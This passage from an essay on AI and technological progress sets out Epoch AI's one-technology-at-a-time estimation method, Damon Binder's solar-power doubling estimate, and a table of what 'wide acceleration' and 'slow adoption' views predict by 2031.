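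People who take rapid AI progress very seriously accept that such delays could determine how fast technology advances. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Forethought, think AI could soon improve itself much faster than it does now. Yet they write that even generally superhuman AI may not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Someone can therefore reasonably expect better AI without expecting faster technology.

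### Estimating one technology at a time

Much of this argument is about averages over all technologies, which is why it is so hard to settle. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes a three-step estimate:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
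2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take, or what resources they would need.

The only public example that Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's study of energy production after AI can do all human work. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, one gigawatt would become about a thousand in 40 weeks. Nobody has the robots yet, so this is an estimate of what engineering would permit under his assumptions, not of when it will happen.

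The same method works on a smaller scale. How much AI can speed up a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain depends mostly on how many microscopes it can use, or whether it can find a faster way to take the pictures.

Such estimates have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Both men showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting when it will arrive. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, and that counting failures might make the record look much worse.

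A rough estimate of what a billion AI systems with the skills of top human experts could build within a few years could still improve the debate. If they could build a desktop nanofactory, smarter systems could too. If they couldn't, anyone who still expects smarter systems to build one that quickly would have to explain what those systems would do differently.

### What each side expects by 2031

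Neither side has published forecasts for most of the eight fields, but their arguments imply different predictions for the next five years. Both expect AI to keep getting better at mathematics and programming, so more theorems won't help show which side is right.

| What to watch by the end of 2031 | Wide acceleration | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI does nearly all of it | People still choose the directions and judge the results |
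| Laboratories | Robots run most routine experiments | Robots remain common only in a few well-funded places |
| Chip density | Growth clearly exceeds the planned 6 to 8 percent a year | Growth stays close to the plan |
| Drugs | A clearly larger share succeeds in human trials | The share stays near one in ten |
| Papers and products | Products begin to improve faster too | Papers multiply and products improve at the old rate |

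The forecast about AI research can be checked first. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer its AI researchers alone to the world's best human team without AI. If that happens but laboratories and factories have changed little by 2031, the case for wide acceleration will be much weaker.

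Five years without a speedup would be much weaker evidence against Forethought's forecast if AI had not yet matched human research effort. Forethought expects a century of progress in a decade only after AI reaches that point, which it thinks could take until the 2040s. The case for slow adoption is easier to test, because it would be hard to defend if several physical technologies began reaching users in half the usual time.
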